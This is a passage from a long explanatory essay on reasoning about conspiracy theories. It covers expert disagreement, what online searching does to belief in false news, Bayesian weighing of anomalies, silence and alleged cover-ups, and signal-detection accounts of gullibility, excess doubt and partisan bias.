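Sometimes two experts disagree and a layperson can't follow the technical argument well enough to judge it. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that might still favour one of them: the arguments each gives, agreement from other experts, other people's assessments of their competence (including qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A listener who finds the premises too technical to check may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other leaves objections unanswered. Goldman accepts this as some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Skill in rebuttal is an especially poor guide to conspiracy claims, because an enthusiast may have spent years preparing answers to questions the specialist has never heard.

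Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence about which experts to trust. Laypeople can judge some of these records without sharing the expertise, because some expert claims become easy to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. An astronomer who keeps predicting eclipses correctly must know something about astronomy. Anyone could likewise see that the mass arrests QAnon promised did not happen.

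Whether to side with the majority is more controversial. If Goldman is right about copying, a guru's thousand devoted followers count for no more than the guru alone. He says that even if creationist scientists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not expect a layperson to side with them, partly because he thinks creationists depend more on a few leaders. A small group of experts may also outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable. The philosopher John Pollock suggested treating experts as independent until there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman replied that people in the same field very often learn from the same teachers, so independence is a poor default.

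David Coady agrees in *When experts disagree* (2006) that counting experts is often a bad idea. But he rejects the principle that dependent opinions add nothing, and says Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. He thinks this matters particularly for rumours. This is plausible, because a rumour that has passed through a hundred people has had a hundred chances to be rejected by someone who knew better. If people tend to drop false rumours sooner than true ones, a rumour's survival is some evidence that it is true.

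In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt discuss Coady's criticisms together with Jennifer Lackey's argument that a person can depend on someone without following them blindly. A doctor who accepts a colleague's diagnosis may have watched that colleague work for years and would notice if something seemed wrong.

These replies weaken Goldman's examples more than his formula. A follower who would have caught some of the leader's mistakes is more likely to agree when the leader is right, so the formula already gives that agreement some weight. Barnett suggests in *Belief Dependence* that if you could have predicted with certainty that twenty thinkers would agree, their shared belief counts for no more than one thinker's belief would alone. A petition signed by 500 engineers is therefore weak evidence if the organisers approached only people who already agreed with them.

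Experts can be useful to one another without working in isolation. *Value of independence between experts* argues that a group is less likely to accept a false hypothesis when its members examine it from a wider range of critical viewpoints. Chemists, doctors and accountants who all read the water office's file and looked for different faults might together be more convincing than ten chemists who repeated one test without speaking to each other.

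*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether laypeople can reliably reach a better-justified judgement by choosing between conflicting experts. *Social Epistemic Warrant?* warns that pseudo-experts rush to exploit people's need to trust someone. They can imitate qualifications and confident answers, though a long record of correct predictions is harder to fake. When the signs are mixed, a layperson can decline to choose, which is often right if the experts really are divided.

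### Levy's case for deference

Levy thinks that when experts have settled a question, laypeople who can't assess the evidence should accept the experts' answer. Scientists also have to rely on work they can't check themselves. He mentions a physics paper with 99 authors. One subgroup spent sixty person-years on its share of the work, which the others could not have repeated. Levy thinks a scientific claim is most secure when a large and diverse group has worked on it for a long time.

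Levy calls a belief bad if the overwhelming weight of evidence is against it and the believer is well placed to know this. He thinks most people who hold such beliefs reason about as well as anyone else, though the usual explanations are bias or faults of character, such as arrogance. On his account, they trust people who seem competent and seem to share their values, as everybody does, but the people they trust are unreliable.

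Levy (2024) acknowledges in *Believing in Shmeliefs* that this explanation covers some beliefs better than others. Someone who thinks the COVID-19 vaccine does more harm than good can cite a small minority of doctors and scientists who agree. The microchip theory has no such backing, and those who repeat it could hardly mistake its promoters for experts.

Levy suspects that many people who report the strangest beliefs don't hold them. He and his colleagues made up a theory that the Canadian military is breeding an army of giant, super-intelligent raccoons, then asked 1,044 Australians about it and six other conspiracy theories. People who endorsed the raccoon theory endorsed about four of the other six on average, compared with 0.5 among those who rejected it. This suggests that joke answers inflate the survey figures, though a few respondents may agree with whatever they are asked.

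Authorities have also misled people who deferred to them. The Public Health Service deceived the men in the Tuskegee study for decades. Levy accepts that official standing never matches reliability perfectly, and that distrust is often a rational response to evidence. He notes that distrust of official health advice is highest among the groups with the worst health, some of whom have suffered neglect or illegal experiments. His remedy is for institutions to become trustworthy, which is sensible but doesn't help a person who must decide today whether to believe an institution with a bad record.

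It may help someone who distrusts an institution to separate its claims about its subject from its claims about its own conduct. The Tuskegee doctors lied about what they were doing to their patients, but they could not have kept up a lie about whether penicillin cures syphilis, because doctors around the world were testing that too. Someone who distrusts a national health agency therefore still has good reason to accept a medical finding that rival institutions in many countries have checked. But when the question is whether the agency hid something, the agency has a stake in the answer, and its medical expertise is not a reason to believe it.

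Someone who distrusts everyone after one betrayal has adopted what the Reuters Institute (2026) calls epistemic nihilism, the view that "no sources of knowledge can be trusted", which would also rule out trusting whistleblowers.

### What happens when people search online

People who are unsure about a story often look it up, as many media literacy guides advise. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments that tested this advice between late 2019 and late 2021. About 14,000 Americans judged popular news articles, most of them only two or three days old, that professional fact-checkers also rated. The table shows how much searching online increased the chance that a participant called a false or misleading article true.

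| Experiment | Who searched | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A randomly chosen group | 5.7 |
| 2 | Everyone, after giving a first rating | 7.1 |
| 3 | As in 2, with the same articles 3 to 6 months later | 6.6 |
| 4 | As in 2, with articles about COVID-19 | 6.7 |
| 5 | A randomly chosen group, using Google | 10.7 |

In the first four experiments, searching made people about a fifth more likely to believe a false article. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called an article false or misleading changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called it true changed to false or misleading.

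The fifth experiment used a browser extension to record people's search results. When they looked up a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site among the top results, compared with 15% for a true article. Searching increased belief in false articles among people whose results were at least 10% unreliable, but made no detectable difference among those who saw only highly reliable sites. Aslett and colleagues note that they did not assign the results at random, so this comparison can't prove the unreliable results caused the false beliefs.

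Search results depended heavily on the words people typed. About 9% of searches used the article's own headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for famine without that word never did. Few reliable outlets use the phrase, so a search for it mostly finds sites that repeat the same story. A reader can easily mistake these copies for independent confirmation.

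Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. The effect was strongest for true stories from low-quality sites and inconsistent for those from mainstream outlets, which most people already believed. So searching seems to have made people more likely to believe articles in general. Since most of the news people see is true, searching could still make them more accurate overall.

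The evidence has other limits. The second, third and fourth experiments had no group that gave two ratings without searching, so some of the change may have come from reconsidering. The fact-checkers often disagreed, and when Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles with a clearer verdict, the results pointed the same way but two of the four were no longer statistically significant. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* found the opposite effect among 104 people, whose average rating of the credibility of misleading videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 after they searched online, though they had not found the videos very credible to begin with.

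People still have reason to look things up, but it makes sense to describe the event in neutral words instead of pasting the headline, and to find out who runs a site before counting it as confirmation. Aslett and colleagues tested only simple advice to search, and call for tests of fuller methods such as lateral reading, in which people leave a page to see what others say about its source.

### An order for the checks

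Suppose posts are circulating about the water engineer's complaint. Looking for the story's origin first saves time, because a reader who can't find the origin has little to weigh.

1. Find the origin. Follow the posts back to the engineer's own statement, and ignore how often people have shared it.
2. Ask what she had access to. She may have run the tests herself, seen the altered records or heard about them from a colleague.
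3. Look up the track records of both the engineer and the water office. Use past claims that somebody has since settled, rather than ones that merely sound right.
4. Consider what each side gains. The office wants to avoid a scandal, and the engineer may be in a dispute over her job. Give more weight to anything that either of them says at their own expense.
5. Count independent routes to the same conclusion. A second engineer with separate samples is one, but ten articles that quote the first engineer are not.
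6. See how each side handles its mistakes. If the engineer got a date wrong, she should say so when someone points it out, and so should the office if it published a wrong figure. When a source regularly corrects itself, the claims it has left standing deserve somewhat more trust.

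## Updating on anomalies, silence and alleged cover-ups

Many conspiracy theories start from puzzling details, which can appear even in stories from honest, independent sources. Supporters must also explain why nobody has proved the plot and why some evidence contradicts it. They usually answer that the plotters kept the secret well and covered their tracks. That is sometimes true, but having to assume it lowers a theory's probability more than people tend to think.

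### Errant data

Keeley uses the term "errant data" for facts that an official account leaves out or that would contradict it. Early news reports said that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) had received a warning before the Oklahoma City bombing, and the official account never explained those reports. Other facts seem to conflict with the account, such as the eleven oddities that the author Jim Keith listed in Timothy McVeigh's behaviour. For example, McVeigh gave a motel his real name although he reportedly had false papers, and he let a police officer walk up to his car although he was armed.

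The theory that the ATF bungled an operation and framed McVeigh explains all of this. Keeley thinks this is a large part of such theories' appeal, but he distrusts it because "not all the available data are, in fact, true". Witnesses misremember, and officials and reporters make early mistakes that they later hate to admit, so a theory that fits every report also fits the false ones. For example, Keeley's own paper lists as errant data the claim that no ATF employees were in the building when the bomb went off, but the ATF agent Luke Franey was in the agency's ninth-floor office and survived.

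Theories that rival an official account have anomalies too. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dentith notes that the official account of Kennedy's death doesn't explain why some witnesses heard more than three shots. But some theories that blame the American government for the September 11 attacks can't explain the video in which Osama bin Laden claimed responsibility. A list of one side's anomalies is of little use until somebody has examined the other side as closely.

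### Why ten anomalies can prove nothing

Suppose a major event leaves 1,000 details that people can check, such as times, documents and witness statements. If each has a 1% chance of looking odd by accident, about ten will look odd even if there was no plot.

The chance of finding at least ten oddities among the 1,000 details is about 54%, but a website that lists those ten can make them seem overwhelming. A reader might multiply ten one-in-a-hundred chances together and get one in a hundred billion billion, which is the chance that ten details picked beforehand would all turn out odd.

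The likelihood ratio also depends on how many oddities a plot would produce. Suppose a plot would add two, for an average of twelve. If the oddities arise independently, a standard formula for counts of rare events (the Poisson distribution) gives:

**likelihood ratio of k oddities = (12 ÷ 10)^k × e^(−2)**

Finding ten oddities gives a ratio of about 0.84, which is slight evidence against the plot. Eleven would be neutral, and fifteen would only double the odds of a plot. A clumsier plot that added ten oddities should produce about twenty in total, so finding only ten would be stronger evidence against it, with a ratio of about 0.05.

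These results depend heavily on how often details look odd by accident. The table varies only that rate, still assuming 1,000 details and a conspiracy that adds two oddities.

| Chance that a detail looks odd by accident | Oddities expected without a plot | Oddities expected with a plot | Likelihood ratio of finding ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 | 7 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 10 | 12 | 0.84 |
| 2% | 20 | 22 | 0.35 |

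The same ten oddities can therefore favour the plot or count against it, and people who collect anomalies rarely know which row applies to their case. They could find out by examining just as closely a similar event that nobody considers suspicious, and counting the oddities there. Without some such comparison, the length of a list of anomalies is almost no evidence.

### When a single anomaly counts

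One anomaly can be strong evidence if somebody predicted it. Suppose the water engineer says, before anyone opens the archive, that the test log for 14 March will be missing. If 1% of logs go missing by accident, and this one has a 50% chance of being missing if she is right, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 50 (provided she could not have removed it herself). But if somebody searches 1,000 logs and then reports that one is missing, the ratio is close to 1, because at least one would almost certainly be missing anyway.

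An anomaly that nobody predicted can also matter if it is very improbable under the rival explanation. In November 1973 the White House disclosed a gap of eighteen and a half minutes in a tape of Nixon talking to his chief of staff three days after the Watergate break-in. His secretary, Rose Mary Woods, said she might have erased about five minutes by accident. A panel of experts then reported that somebody had erased the tape in at least five separate segments. Five accidental erasures in the same conversation are much harder to believe than one. The separate erasures were good evidence that somebody had erased the tape on purpose, although they could not show who had done it or what was said.

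### What silence is worth

Absence of evidence counts against a claim in proportion to the chance, d, that evidence would have surfaced if the claim were true. Silence has a probability of 1 − d if a plot exists and is certain if there is no plot to expose, so its likelihood ratio is 1 − d. The table applies this to three alleged plots, using invented values of d. Each plot starts at a probability of 10% to isolate the effect of silence, although the largest would normally start far lower.

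| Alleged plot | Chance that evidence would have surfaced (d) | Likelihood ratio of silence | Credence after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four officials, last month, and nobody has looked | 2% | 0.98 | 9.8% |
| The same four, after a search of their files | 50% | 0.5 | 5.3% |
| Several hundred people, fifty years ago, after many inquiries | 95% | 0.05 | 0.6% |

The objection "There is no evidence" is therefore a poor one against the first theory and a very good one against the third. The second row shows the effect of a proper search. In a later paper, summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Keeley argued that a theory becomes less credible when diligent searches fail to find evidence for it and similar searches in similar cases have succeeded.

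Investigators also have to look where evidence could still exist. The CIA destroyed most of its MKUltra files, so a later search for them in its archive would have found nothing whether or not the programme had existed. Anyone who has already used a leak model like Grimes's to lower the prior should not count the silence again.

Early in an investigation, d is usually small. The Blog of the APA's *The Warped Epistemology of Conspiracy Theories* (2020) accepts that an early failure to find evidence should not deter investigators. Keeley points out that Nixon obstructed the Watergate inquiries and that Oliver North obstructed inquiries into the Iran-Contra affair, in which White House staff secretly funded Nicaraguan rebels. Anyone who had insisted on quick proof would have dropped both theories too soon.

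Under the formula, a lack of evidence can never favour the plot, though some believers treat it as a sign of how well the plotters have hidden the evidence. Even perfect concealment would make d zero and the ratio exactly 1, which is neutral. The exception is when an innocent party would have spoken. If the water office has published its test results every month for ten years and suddenly stops, its silence is an anomaly that may well be more likely if there is something to hide.

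### The price of a cover-up

Using a plot to explain an event, such as the death of Julius Caesar, is different from using one to explain away evidence, such as photographs of a round Earth (Cardiff University). Adding a cover-up to a theory makes the contrary evidence more likely if the theory is true but, like almost any added detail, lowers the theory's prior probability. Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, calls this the likelihood-prior trade-off.

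Suppose there is a 10% chance that officials are hiding contamination, and a 5% chance that, if so, they have also bribed the university laboratory to report clean water. The probability of both is 0.5%. The laboratory then reports clean water. If an unbribed laboratory would certainly have detected contamination, the only remaining possibilities are a plot with bribery (0.5%) and no plot (90%). The probability of a plot is therefore 0.5/90.5, or about 0.6%. A believer who says "they bribed the laboratory" and stays at 10% has used the bribery to explain the report without accounting for how unlikely the bribery was.

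Separate evidence of bribery would make the clean report count less against the plot. If bank records show payments from the mayor to the laboratory's director, the chance of bribery, given a plot, might rise from 5% to 60%. The clean report would then lower credence in the plot only from 10% to about 6%, even before counting the payments as evidence of the plot itself.

A real cover-up may conceal something other than the alleged plot. A few weeks before Kennedy's assassination, Lee Harvey Oswald left a note at the FBI's office in Dallas. FBI agent James Hosty later testified that after Oswald's death he tore up the note and flushed it down a toilet on his superior's orders. The FBI had an obvious reason to hide the note even if Oswald acted alone, because it had been in contact with him and had failed to stop him. The note's destruction is strong evidence that the FBI wanted to avoid embarrassment,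 but much weaker evidence that anyone helped Oswald.

### Glorious and desperate rescues

Poth and Dolega borrow two terms from Strevens for attempts to save a theory from contrary evidence. A glorious rescue correctly blames a weak auxiliary hypothesis. A desperate rescue keeps the theory by giving up an auxiliary hypothesis that had better support than the theory.

Neptune was a glorious rescue. Newton's theory had succeeded for well over a century, while astronomers had little reason to assume that they knew of every planet. The rescue also told them where to look. In September 1846 Johann Galle pointed a telescope at the place Le Verrier had calculated and found the planet within one degree of it. (Poth and Dolega credit the discovery to Herschel's telescope, but William Herschel had discovered Uranus, not Neptune.)

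Their other example of success is Watergate, where people kept suspecting a plot by doubting the White House's denials. Poth and Dolega say that the tapes justified this "if only retrospectively", which would not have helped anyone judging the matter in the summer of 1972. But separate evidence was already available that summer. One of the burglars, James McCord, was the security coordinator of Nixon's re-election committee. On August 1 The Washington Post reported that a $25,000 cheque meant for the campaign had ended up in another burglar's bank account. Doubting the denials was reasonable well before anybody outside the White House knew the tapes existed.

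Poth and Dolega's example of a desperate rescue is defending the microchip theory by claiming that Bill Gates bribed a nurse to inject him with salt water. Health workers have a long record of giving people the injections they say they are giving, while the microchip theory has no record of success. Poth and Dolega accept that desperate rescues differ from others only in degree. They say their account does not settle which kind protects the theory that the CIA was involved in the American crack epidemic.

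A sensible attempt to rescue a theory can still fail. Le Verrier's proposal of an unseen planet, Vulcan, was sensible when he first made it, since the same method had found Neptune. He later predicted that Vulcan might cross the face of the Sun in March 1877, but astronomers who watched for it saw nothing. After enough failures like this, anyone who still believed in Vulcan needed a new excuse each time.

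### Does the theory predict anything new?

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging theories by how they develop over time. In his account, scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of central claims and a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses that they can change. A programme is progressive if these changes lead to successful predictions of new facts, and degenerating if they only accommodate facts that would otherwise have refuted it.

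In 2002 the philosopher Steve Clarke applied this test to conspiracy theories. He classed the Watergate theory as progressive because it led journalists to predict accurately how the people involved would behave and to make accurate claims about what they had already done. He thought the theory that Elvis Presley faked his death was degenerating. If Presley were alive, his relatives should have behaved strangely in ways people could check, but the theory led to no such discovery.

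A prediction counts in a theory's favour only if it is specific and would probably fail if the theory were false. "The government will deny it" and "more will come out" don't meet this condition. Clarke later argued that some theories, including the claim that explosives brought down the World Trade Center, are not developed enough to be either progressive or degenerating. He suggested that harsh criticism online discourages their supporters from stating exactly what they think happened. A theory that only raises questions makes no predictions that could count for or against it.

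Pigden objected that Clarke had not shown that conspiracy theories usually degenerate, and that historians accept many of them. This is a good objection to a general verdict, but it doesn't rule out applying the test to individual theories. Clarke now opposes dismissing conspiracy theories as a class. Charles Sturt University's *When conspiracy theorists win* reports his argument that people first dismissed some respectable theories about conspiracies as "just conspiracy theories".

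On a more practical level, Basham objects that Clarke gives no usable standard for deciding when a programme has become degenerate, though he blames this on Lakatos's approach rather than on Clarke. According to the Blog of the APA, there is likewise no "bright line" at which a reasonable suspicion turns into paranoia. A believer can therefore always ask for more time, and will occasionally be right.

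### Deciding in advance what would change your mind

Someone using Bayes' rule doesn't have to decide when to abandon a theory, because their credence can fall a little with each failure. But they have to estimate the likelihoods honestly, which is difficult once they know the result. A practical answer to Basham is to write down beforehand how each possible result would change one's credence.

Suppose a resident thinks there is a 10% chance of a cover-up at the water office, and an outside auditor is about to examine the test logs. Before the audit, the resident writes down these estimates.

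| Result of the audit | Chance if there is a cover-up | Chance if there is none | Likelihood ratio | Her credence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered entries | 60% | 2% | 30 | 77% |
| No altered entries | 40% | 98% | 0.41 | 4% |

The 40% already includes the possibility that the auditor is careless or takes a bribe. If he finds nothing and she then says that the office must have bribed him, she is counting that possibility twice. She can raise the 40% if she learns something new about him, but she should write down what she learned and ask whether she would still have trusted him if he had found altered entries. If she would have, she is objecting to him only because of his result.

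The record should include the date, the estimates, the result and the new credence. Before the result arrives, it is best to show the estimates to somebody who disagrees. Her neighbour, who trusts the water office, should also write down what would make him suspicious. Otherwise he can dismiss altered entries as clerical errors as easily as she can dismiss a clean audit.

A few entries can be a better guide to when to stop than a general rule. Three audits like this one, by unconnected auditors, would lower her estimate from 10% to under 1% if none found anything. If her record still shows 10% after that, she can see that something has gone wrong and look for the entry where it happened.

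### Signs that the reasoning has gone wrong

One sign is that every result makes the believer more confident. If the resident would take altered entries as proof of a cover-up and clean logs as proof of a skilful one, she already knows that the audit will make her more confident. She should therefore be more confident now, and she can learn nothing from the audit. If her estimates are honest, the possible rises and falls in her confidence balance once each is weighted by its probability. Before the audit, her confidence has about an 8% chance of rising to 77% and a 92% chance of falling to 4%, which averages out at the 10% she started with.

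Another warning sign is a growing list of alleged plotters, although the list can also grow when the conspiracy is real. The Watergate investigation began with five burglars and eventually reached the president, but investigators added people because cheques, testimony and tapes implicated them. Keeley worries about theories that add people because those people investigated and found no plot. He recommends following a theory over time to see how much distrust it requires. Clarke replies that believers can often limit their distrust to particular people and issues, so it is worth recording who must be lying if the theory is true, and what evidence, apart from their disagreement with it, suggests that they are.

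The last error, counting related anomalies as independent evidence, is easy to miss because each step looks careful. Suppose someone finds ten timestamps that contradict the official account of a fire, gives each a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of arson, and multiplies them to get 1,024. That would raise a 1% credence in arson to about 91%. They then learn that all ten times came from one security system whose clock was an hour slow. The timestamps are a single anomaly, so with a ratio of 2 the credence should have risen only to about 2%, and now that the slow clock explains them, it should return to 1%.

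## Checking for gullibility, excess doubt and political loyalty

People can be wrong about an alleged conspiracy by believing a false claim or by rejecting a true one. Most advice about conspiracy theories warns only against the first mistake. Anyone who laughed at the Media burglars' suspicions in February 1971 made the second, which is hard to notice because people who dismiss a claim seldom look for the documents that would confirm it.

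### Sensitivity and threshold

Radar operators can make the same two errors, mistaking birds for an aircraft or an aircraft for birds. According to the John Templeton Foundation, a 1947 memorandum on radar accuracy by the mathematician Jess Marcum laid the groundwork for signal detection theory, which psychologists now use to study how people judge claims. The theory distinguishes between sensitivity, which is how well a person tells true claims from false ones, and threshold, which is how convincing a claim has to seem before the person calls it true.

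Both come from two percentages: the share of true claims a person accepts (H) and the share of false claims they accept (F).

**sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)**

**threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]**

Here z expresses a percentage as a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. A person with a sensitivity of 0 does no better than guessing. A positive threshold means the person leans towards saying "false", and a negative one means they lean towards "true".

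Suppose Ruth and Walter judge the same long list of conspiracy claims.

| | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Sensitivity | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 80% | 60% | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Walter | 40% | 5% | 1.4 | 0.9 |

Walter is much better at telling true claims from false ones, yet he misses most of the real conspiracies. He could fix this just by lowering his threshold for accepting a claim. If he lowered it until he accepted 80% of the true claims, as Ruth does, he would accept only about 29% of the false ones. Telling Ruth to be more sceptical would mostly replace accepting false claims with rejecting true ones. If she became suspicious enough to accept only 5% of the false claims, she would accept only about 15% of the true ones.

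Which of them makes fewer mistakes depends on how many of the claims are true. If 100 of 1,000 claims are true, Ruth gets 560 wrong and Walter 105. If 800 are true, Ruth gets 280 wrong and Walter 490.

### How suspicious and unsuspicious people differ

Most psychologists have studied only how people respond to unfounded conspiracy theories, so their results can't reveal excess doubt. In *To Believe or Not to Believe in Conspiracy Claims?*, Tagand, Muller and colleagues (2026) also included warranted claims, testing 331 French speakers in one study and 576 English speakers in another. Compared with people high in conspiracy mentality, those low in it believed less in conspiracies and underestimated how common they are. But they were better at telling warranted claims from unwarranted ones.

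On average, then, unsuspicious people are more like Walter and suspicious people more like Ruth. Nobody has a full count of real conspiracies, so the underestimate is presumably measured against the claims the researchers chose. The same people might have looked well calibrated on a list with fewer warranted claims.

It is less clear that suspicion itself makes people worse at telling plausible claims from implausible ones. *Blinded by the Lies or Lifting the Blinds?* reports surveys in Germany and the UK about eight plausible and eight implausible conspiracy theories. Conspiracy mentality mainly predicted how credible people found the theories in general, whether plausible or not. Knowledge about the news media and actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to look for and take seriously evidence against one's own view) predicted how well people told the two kinds apart.

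By contrast, Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, found that people with a stronger conspiracy mentality were worse at telling true statements from false ones. The correlation was weak for political headlines (−0.14) and much stronger for statements about COVID-19 vaccines (−0.48). But participants mostly weren't being asked to tell real plots from imagined ones, so the studies may not conflict.

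Good reasoning seems to protect people from gullibility but not from excess doubt. In *Just Because It's a Conspiracy Theory Doesn't Mean They're Not Out to Get You*, Frenken, Reusch and Imhoff (2024) used invented theories that other people had already rated for plausibility. One plausible theory had a shadowy organisation using AI to sway elections, and one implausible theory had a government staging a terrorist attack before a vote. People who did worse on a test of analytic thinking believed the implausible theories more, but test scores had no detectable relationship with belief in the plausible ones.

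The two sets of theories might have differed in other ways, so Frenken and colleagues then varied the evidence for a single theory. Over three rounds, participants saw evidence that supported either the conspiracy or an innocent explanation of the same event. Less rational thinkers were more likely to endorse the conspiracy when the evidence favoured the innocent explanation. When the evidence favoured the conspiracy, rational thinkers were no more likely than anyone else to accept it.

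In *Are conspiracy beliefs a sign of flawed cognition?* (2024), Imhoff and Bertlich argue that much earlier research is less informative than it looks. If a questionnaire lists only far-fetched theories, it will show that poor reasoners believe more of them, just as they are more likely to believe other far-fetched statements. However, they concede that even general conspiracy mentality went with somewhat weaker reasoning in their group's two studies, both in Germany. They suspect that the link would weaken or even reverse in very corrupt countries, where suspicion is more often correct.

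### Knowing what one does not know

People can also misjudge how much they know. In *Knowing what I don't know*, Pummerer, Winter and colleagues (2025) gave 1,231 people in Germany and the United States 30 general-knowledge statements, such as "Mont Blanc is the highest mountain in the world." Participants said whether each was true and how sure they were, from 50% (guessing) to 100%. Some people were much surer of their right answers than of their wrong ones, while others were about equally sure of both.

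People who were worse at this believed more in popular conspiracy theories, even after Pummerer and colleagues controlled for participants' knowledge. The statements had nothing to do with conspiracies, so the result can't come from believers defending a favourite theory. But the effect was small, explaining roughly 1% of the differences in belief. It also disappeared when the researchers controlled for actively open-minded thinking, which they measured only in the American sample. Most participants doubted the theories, so the study is weak evidence about firm believers.

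Strong doubters can be just as certain as strong believers. *Convictions or Plausibility Judgements?* reports that among people who completely agreed or completely disagreed with a conspiracy theory, 77% thought the available evidence definitively proved them right. Some of them were surely correct, such as those who rejected the flat Earth theory. The figure combines believers and doubters, so it can't show which group is more overconfident.

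### A lower threshold for one's own side

In politics, most people seem to have at least two thresholds for accepting a claim, rather than the single one assumed so far. Myside bias is a tendency to accept claims that suit one's views more readily than claims that don't, whether or not they are true.

Hubeny and colleagues asked 274 Democrats and Republicans to judge 80 headlines, half true and half false. Equal numbers favoured each party. Participants accepted 28% of the false headlines but rejected 54% of the true ones. Their threshold for accepting a headline was on average 0.66 lower when it suited their side. With a gap that size, somebody who accepts half of the claims that suit their side would accept only about a quarter of equally credible claims that don't. A second study, on COVID-19 vaccines, found a larger gap of 0.90.

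Hubeny and colleagues measured 15 traits to find out who is most prone to myside bias, but none reliably predicted it in both studies. Actively open-minded thinkers were better at telling true from false, but they favoured their own side as much as other people did. This is a problem for psychologists who define this style of thinking by its power to prevent myside bias. One suggestion is that it prevents the bias for weakly held opinions but not for convictions. Either way, thoughtful people can't assume they are free of it.

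In *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, a review of their research, Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026) treat myside bias as a separate cause of error, alongside poor discernment and a low threshold for accepting claims. Myside bias seems to do more harm by making people reject truths than by making them believe falsehoods. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding How We Interpret and Share Misinformation*, Gawronski says that people's scepticism towards true information that conflicts with their beliefs is "three times larger than gullibility".

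A much larger body of evidence supports the same conclusion. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) combined results from 67 articles, covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People generally rated true news as more accurate than false news, and their mistakes leaned slightly towards doubt. They showed a clear lean towards doubt, of 0.58 standard deviations, when news went against their politics. When it suited their politics, they leaned towards belief by 0.20, which could have been chance. They were about equally good at telling true from false in both cases.

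These experiments include far more false stories than most people see in a normal day, and participants may guess that some are fake. That could explain part of the general doubt, but not why people doubted unwelcome news so much more than welcome news.

Wanting to be right may not be enough to overcome partisan bias. In earlier experiments, offering people a reward for accuracy often made their answers about well-known statistics and debunked headlines much less partisan, which suggests that some of them already knew the right answers. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) gave 1,344 American conservatives and liberals political statements they had not seen before, and partisan beliefs persisted despite the incentives. A new accusation against a politician resembles those unfamiliar statements much more than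 it resembles a debunked headline.

### When the same evidence drives people apart

When two people read the same evidence and end up further apart, that doesn't by itself show that either is biased. In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Afterwards both groups held their original views more strongly. Many psychologists took this as irrationality, but *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed that people who follow Bayes' rule can diverge in the same way.

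In their example, Alice is 80% confident that the death penalty deters crime, but she is also 80% confident that most experts think it doesn't. She assumes that if the experts are right, each study has a 90% chance of being correct. If they are wrong, their bias makes each study no more accurate than a coin toss. Two studies will therefore conflict 18% of the time if the experts are right and 50% of the time if they are wrong. Alice then learns that the two studies conflict.

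| Possibility | Chance of conflicting studies | Alice before | Alice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It deters, and experts think so | 18% | 16% | 7.2% |
| It deters, but experts think not | 50% | 64% | 80.5% |
| It does not deter, but experts think it does | 50% | 4% | 5.0% |
| It does not deter, and experts think not | 18% | 16% | 7.2% |

Alice takes the conflict as a sign that the experts are wrong. She thinks they disagree with her, so her confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%. Bob starts with the opposite views on both questions, so his confidence falls from 20% to 12%. Neither has reasoned incorrectly, but at least one of them must be wrong about what experts think, which they could look up.

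The two residents who read the water office's clean records both became less confident of a plot, though by different amounts. Alice's and Bob's confidence moved in opposite directions because they disagreed about something other than the main claim that affects what the evidence means. If they had agreed on how likely the conflicting studies were if deterrence works and if it doesn't, their confidence would have had to move in the same direction.

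This shows that such a shift can be rational, but not that it was rational in 1979. Jern and colleagues note that nobody knows what the participants assumed. They also discuss a 1995 study in which people read arguments for the official account of Kennedy's assassination and for a conspiracy. Only people with strong opinions moved apart, and the models in the paper can't explain why those with weaker opinions did not.

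To control what people assumed, Jern and colleagues invented a medical case with two conflicting test results and told participants how common each disease was. In some versions, these rates meant that anyone following Bayes' rule should become more confident in the original diagnosis. Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues repeated the experiment with 314 Americans in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025). In the version where people should have become more confident, 45% did, compared with 31% in a version where their confidence should have stayed the same. But average confidence hardly differed between the two versions, so people polarised less than an ideal reasoner would have.

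There is a limit to how much polarisation this can excuse. Dorst, in *Rational Polarization*, points out that under the standard Bayesian assumptions, it is irrational to polarise in a way that one could have predicted, whatever one's background beliefs. Alice didn't know beforehand that the studies would conflict, and two studies against deterrence would have lowered her confidence. Somebody who knows that a month of political news will leave them surer of their party's case, whatever happens in that month, has no such excuse. (Dorst thinks even some predictable polarisation is rational, but has to give up the standard assumptions to defend it.)

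### Four checks and the evidence for them

Gawronski, Nahon and Ng argue in *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions* that a remedy should fit the cause of the error. A lesson in spotting fake websites might help Ruth, but it would do little for Walter, who already rejects nearly everything false. The four checks below mainly address myside bias and misplaced confidence, and some are much better supported by evidence than others.

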